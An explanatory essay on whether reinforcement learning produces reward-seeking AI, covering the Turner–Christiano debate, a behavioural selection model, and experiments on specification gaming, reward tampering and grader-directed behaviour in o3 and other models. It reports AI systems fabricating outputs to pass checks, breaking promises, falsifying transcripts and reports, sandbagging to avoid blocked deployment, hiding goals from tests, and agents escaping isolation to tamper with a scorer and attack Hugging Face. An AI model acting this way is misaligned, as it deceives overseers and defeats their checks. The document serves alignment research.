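His best evidence that the alternative can work is that people, the only intelligent minds known to have values compatible with human ones, did not get those values by learning to maximise a robust evaluation. Paul Christiano replied that this is weak evidence about AI training, because human brains do much more than learn from a reward signal. He also thought that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

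### How strongly training favours reward-seeking

Ngo had made a similar argument in 2020, but he thought Turner had greatly overstated the case. Researchers who talk about agents maximising reward are not always making the mistake Turner describes, and improving the reward function remains one of the few ways developers can improve a system's motives. Rewarding a system for lying, for example, will tend to make it less honest. Turner accepted this for obvious cases, but said he had little idea how to tell which subtler changes to a reward would produce better motives.

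Christiano objected that selection does favour reward-seeking. No practical reward matches the intended task perfectly, so an agent that does whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than one that tries to do the task. This is a good reason to expect that training will eventually produce the reward-seeking agent.

A small model shows what this depends on. Suppose a system starts each task by choosing either to do it as intended or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The second strategy earns d more reward on average because the grader sometimes makes mistakes. The system chooses the second strategy with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the only parameter. With a step size of 1, the average policy-gradient update raises z by p(1 − p)d. The table gives the approximate number of updates before the system chooses the second strategy half the time.

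| Probability of reward-seeking at the start | d = 0.05 | d = 0.001 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,200 | 108,000 | Never |
| 1 in a million | 20 million | 1 billion | Never |

If the reward never departs from the task, training does not favour reward-seeking, as Turner argued. If it sometimes does, reward-seeking eventually becomes dominant, as Christiano argued, but this may take longer than any real training run. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how probable reward-seeking is at the start. Ngo thought this probability would be low, because reward is an abstract concept that policies usually do not observe, but he pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent system will know about reward from what it has learned about machine learning. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that training would find reward-seeking policies before AI systems could take over alignment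 research from people. The numbers in the table only illustrate the disagreement, because a real network's behaviour does not divide into two separate strategies.

The model also assumes that the system keeps encountering cases in which the two strategies differ. Turner describes an agent that training has taught to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries, so it stays out of the maze and the update never happens. A critic objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward of 100, and would go in to get it. The critic is right if the agent chooses plans by their predicted reward, but Turner may be right if it chooses them by a learned sense of what is worth having.

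Some researchers do believe that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers, the view Turner attacks. In a later note on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio said this at a workshop and cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues on agents that take control of their reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, agrees with its main point that training a system on reward does not by definition make it pursue reward. But he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and regrets that his review may have given readers the opposite impression.

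### Systems that remember, plan or search

A policy-gradient method doesn't model the world or plan, but the system it trains may do both. An answer to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) describes a simple case. A small network with no input repeatedly chooses between a left arm and a right arm. The left arm gives more reward, so training teaches the network to choose left. If someone then freezes the network and swaps the arms, it keeps choosing left forever.

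Now suppose the agent is a recurrent network, which has a memory, and it receives its past rewards as input. The same algorithm trains it, but the trainers occasionally swap the arms. With its parameters frozen, this network chooses the old arm about five times after a swap, gets no reward, and then switches. It has learned something equivalent to Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a recent swap by four. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, five failures raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, and switching becomes the better choice.

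So you can't tell whether a trained system tracks reward from the fact that its learning algorithm has no model of the world, or has one that leaves out reward. But the recurrent network needed its rewards as input, and choosing an arm has no purpose apart from the reward, so the example can't show whether such a system would choose reward over a task when the two conflict, as Turner's definition requires.

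Some systems also use a reward function directly to choose their outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A programmer wrote this maximisation into the system, so there is no need to guess whether the system learned it. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, which is similar to the limit on a quantilizer. If n is 16, the reward model's errors on very rare answers will seldom matter, but the designer would need a reward model that is close to safe to maximise if n were a billion.

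AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, is a disputed case. It searches through possible moves and favours those with the highest estimated chance of winning. Turner holds that it optimises this learned estimate rather than the reward. His critics reply that more search corrects errors in the estimate, so the whole system comes closer to choosing the moves that maximise the true reward. The dispute matters little to a designer, because a planner with enough computing power will exploit errors in whatever numbers guide its search, and numbers learned from a faulty reward will tend to repeat the reward's faults.

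### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) combines much of this debate in one framework. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training gives more influence to patterns that lead to rewarded actions. One can then predict a deployed system's motives by working out which motives would gain influence through the actions they cause in training.

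The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent can earn more by also satisfying tests that contain mistakes and raising its reward-model score, so wanting the code to pass correct tests is not the fittest motive. Another possible motive is to maximise the reward recorded in the log files. If the agent can't edit the files, it has to do well on the tests to raise that number, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit them without affecting the reward that the training algorithm uses, the edits earn it nothing and training does not strengthen the motive. A motive's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

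Three kinds of motive score about equally well in this example.

| What the system pursues | Why it scores highly in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or continued influence over behaviour | Reward is the goal, or leads directly to it | Probably whatever training would reward |
| Some long-term goal of its own | High reward gets it deployed, which gives it power later | Try to gain power |
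| A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing graders | The aims together match what earns reward | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

The table omits the motive that the developers intended, because a model with that motive earns slightly less whenever the reward is flawed, but training could still produce it. Training never optimises behaviour completely, and many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering tricks that would have raised their reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares its method to Bayesian reasoning, with selection as the evidence and other influences setting the prior. Much of the prior for a language model comes from its first stage of training, on human text.

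Other influences favour different kinds of system. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favours both reward-seekers and systems with long-term goals. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours long-term goals. But a system with such a goal has to work out each time why reward would serve it, and training may favour systems that skip this step. The model has no way to measure these influences against one another, so its result is a list of candidates and reasons without probabilities.

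Developers also select among systems by testing them before release, and may retrain a system if they dislike what they find. In one such test, they credibly offer the system high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its goal, but a system whose goal is to be deployed declines. Such testing can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave systems that are better at hiding their goals. Developers can also change the task to match the reward. If training rewards a trick they can't prevent, they can tell the system during training that the trick is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to disobey instructions. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

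*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) adds that the model leaves out how a system's motives change when it reflects on them, and that reflection may be the most important cause. It also predicts a kind of cultural evolution once AI systems have better memories and communicate more with one another. Another weakness, noted in the December post, is that each update depends on the patterns earlier updates left behind. If graders catch and penalise an agent for a trick early on, for example, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. If training depends heavily on such accidents, knowing which motives score highest will help little.

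### What a designer has to predict

If training produces something other than a reward maximiser, the designer no longer has to show that her reward function is harmless at its optimum. The cleaning robot's function can give its highest value to a covered dirt sensor, as long as the robot does not cover the sensor during training or acquire the goal of doing so. She can try to prevent both by fixing the sensor out of reach while the robot learns, much as Turner would keep the button away. She still needs a safe optimum for systems that search directly for a high score, and the optimum is still relevant for systems that observe their reward and keep learning from it.

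She must now predict what the robot will do outside its training. In the example with two parameters, she can tell from their values how much dirt and wood matter to it. But a large network has billions of parameters, and no theorem connects a reward function, a set of training situations and a starting network to the motives that result. Two networks can earn the same reward at every step of training and still behave differently in the first house with dirty carpets. She can test the robot for such differences in new houses before she sells it. Those tests would reveal that it had learned to go over wood, but a more capable system that had the goal of being deployed would have a reason to pass them.

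## What experiments show about trained systems and reward

An experiment on a trained system can look for specification gaming, tampering or reward-seeking, but finding one does not establish the others. For example, a model may hard-code the expected answers out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a strongly reward-seeking model may behave well because its grader rewards good behaviour.

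### Specification gaming in eight tasks

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another task, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A third measures whether a customer-service assistant more often withholds its rating link from rude customers than from friendly ones.

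Every leading model tested gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The average rise was 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to do so.

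Telling a model not to use the specific trick lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but a developer can only forbid a trick they already know about.

The tasks cannot show why a model cheats. Several prompts explain how the scoring works, so a model that treats passing the check as its job would act just like a model whose goal is reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading models' training data, so they could not tell whether those models had learned similar tricks in training or whether training in reasoning makes models look for shortcuts in general. The tasks are short, and the leading models date from 2025.

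### Tampering

In December 2025, Alex Turner replied to readers who thought results like these refuted his 2022 claim that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward. He argued that people use "reward hacking" for both tampering and specification gaming, and that nearly everything they had observed was specification gaming. As evidence on tampering, he cited an earlier Anthropic study that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

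This shows that the model rarely tampered in that experiment. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a system that has hardly ever tampered has had little chance to learn that tampering increases reward.

When a model can easily alter its own reward, training can quickly produce tampering. Africa and Ting proved that a model rewarded with its own grades does best by always giving itself full marks. They also tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question and then graded its answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy, which the grade did not affect.

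The difference was largest for one-sentence news summaries. Grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive. Some of that may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which shows that a system can tamper while still doing its task.

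Inflating the grade is tampering, because the model sets the number that its training process receives. But it does not require reward-seeking. Every high grade brought a high reward, so training directly strengthened the habit of writing high grades, and neither model had to form any belief about a grader.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting the reward prevents such problems. An agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and extra reward for relieving three "needs", which grew over time. Each need started at 0.5, and the extra reward at each step was the fall in the sum of their squares, so it was negative when the needs grew. Its total over an episode therefore could not exceed the starting sum, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

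Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action, the agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They could still have earned more reward by doing the task. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that reached the goal with one or two resets earned at least 1.46, while the agents earned about 0.7. Their choices stayed almost random. In the four versions of the experiment, they used the reset for between 6% and 27% of their actions, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among its seven actions at random.

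This objective is safe to maximise if the agent can see the whole grid, because the highest-scoring behaviour then completes the task, but training on it worked poorly. In one version, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could also reset their needs learned it in 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 per reset raised this to 20 of 20, but a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 of 20. The agents were tiny networks that saw only part of the grid, so the result may not carry over to language models.

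### How to tell a reward-seeker from a system that pursues its task

A model whose goal is to do what its user asked and one whose goal is to please its grader will give the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the user asked. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish them, and more training on the same kind of task does not train them to behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

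Stating the false belief in the prompt works badly because capable models recognise the prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to the user while seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model with about 9,000 invented documents, including news articles, company memos and textbooks. The documents describe what graders and other parties prefer, but never show an AI acting on those preferences, since a model might simply imitate that behaviour.

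Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in Python code, where single and double marks mean the same thing. If the model switches to single marks, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The documents therefore describe two parties who disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single marks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

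(share of programs with single marks when the grader prefers them) − (the same share when the leadership prefers them)

If the shares were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. For the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, the gaps indicated the right party in all four tests. The version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is still a reason not to conclude much from small gaps.

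### Results for o3 and for models trained to cheat

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. None had had safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, so the later checkpoints probably had not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on short programming problems, but results on some other tests were mixed.

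Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty, because using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
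|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. When it kept its promise, it went against what it believed the leadership wanted. It seems to have been about as honest as it believed its grader wanted it to be.

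Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The training rewarded programs for passing tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it is tampering, since the tests produced the reward. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

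The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run, and OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it. The tests are mostly short. Training on the documents may change more than the model's beliefs, and a model that shows no gap may have failed to recall the documents. The measure requires only that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, so a student who adapts an essay to an examiner's known tastes would count as reward-seeking.

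### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how the test generates its flags.

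Submitting a flag obtained in this way would have been specification gaming and would have worked. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained as intended. So they turned to tampering, looking for ways to alter the scorer, replace the target programs with easier ones and falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked output, although METR saw only small trials of the technique.

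About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the reasoning METR analysed, about 60% of agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its source code. About 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though METR often found the two motives hard to separate.

As in the experiment with invented documents, a false belief about a grader seems to have shaped what the agents did, but here nobody ran a second set of agents with the opposite belief. Many agents also helped others to their own disadvantage. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to find out how the scorer worked. An agent pursuing only a high score for itself would not do this unless it had given up on passing, as some had.

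METR inferred these motives from what the agents wrote while reasoning, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. It could not run the main model involved, and it did not study how training had produced the behaviour. Agents given an impossible task could not pass honestly, so their behaviour does not show whether they would have preferred a high score to doing the task properly.

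### Turner's predictions

In 2025 Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a "reward optimizer", and he specified what published result would prove him wrong. A trained system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. It would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and to have learned this behaviour from standard training, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward. He also made a second, stronger prediction about whether such behaviour would come from reinforcement learning itself or from imitating texts about AIs that chase reward.

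None of the 2026 results meets these criteria. In the promise test, the model could please its grader by finishing the task or by being honest, but it could not interfere with the signal. The Hugging Face agents tried to interfere with it, but many of them could not do their task at all. The models that edited test files come closest to meeting the criteria, but Redwood Research had built them to cheat, and Højmark and colleagues did not offer them a choice between reward and a completed task.

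The results make Turner's description of the evidence out of date. In 2025 he could say that observed cheating was almost entirely specification gaming, but the agents that worked on altering ExploitGym's scorer were attempting to tamper. He also said that nobody had experimental data on systems that pursue reward without tampering, and the o3 study now provides some.

Turner had already come to consider reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. The o3 results fit this account, but they provide little evidence for or against his stronger prediction, since all the checkpoints came from a model that had already learned from human text.

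### Everywhere, or only when a grader may be present

Reinforcement learning may have taught models a general habit of working out what a grader would reward, or they may do this only in situations that resemble their training and testing. Højmark and colleagues allow for the second possibility by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models reason about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario they are in. Such reasoning increased during o3's capabilities training, in both safety and capability tests. In one safety test, reasoning about being tested became more common over the course of training when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about scoring or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled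 conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

These figures favour the narrower view, but they count only what models write down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of transcripts and wrote about the grader in about 31%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that a tool that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The gaps Højmark and colleagues found in their own experiments appeared on simple Python problems, but only after the models had learned about the grader's preferences from thousands of documents.

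OpenAI also found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of o3's training in which this reasoning increased, so frequent successful cheating does not seem necessary for the increase. One possible explanation is that thinking about hidden tests often helps a model meet an unclear requirement honestly, and the reward then strengthens the thinking along with the good answer.

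### For its own sake, or as a means

A model might want a grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a means to avoid retraining or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives, since both lead a model to follow its grader as long as the grader has power over it. Once the grader lost that power, a model that wanted approval only as a means would have no reason to go on behaving well. A model that wanted approval as an end would have no clear goal if there were no grader to give it.

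The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 models contains hints of concern both for reward and for later consequences. A late o3 checkpoint wrote that it cared only about its grade for the current conversation. When a high score would have blocked its deployment, the released o3 deliberately underperformed in about 11% of samples, compared with about 2% for the late checkpoint. OpenAI thinks it did so at least partly because it was concerned about the consequences. Turner warns that even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous, because a model may use the word loosely to mean doing well, or may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text.

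Further training can make the motive harder to see. In the test with the regulatory reports, the late checkpoint reasoned about scoring or oversight in 55% of samples and misbehaved in 95%. For the released o3, these figures were 3% and under 1%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model acquired better reasons for being honest or stopped writing down the old ones. To find out, experimenters would need to make a model believe that no grader can affect it. Invented documents might do this for present models, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether this will work on more capable ones, which may notice the implanted belief.
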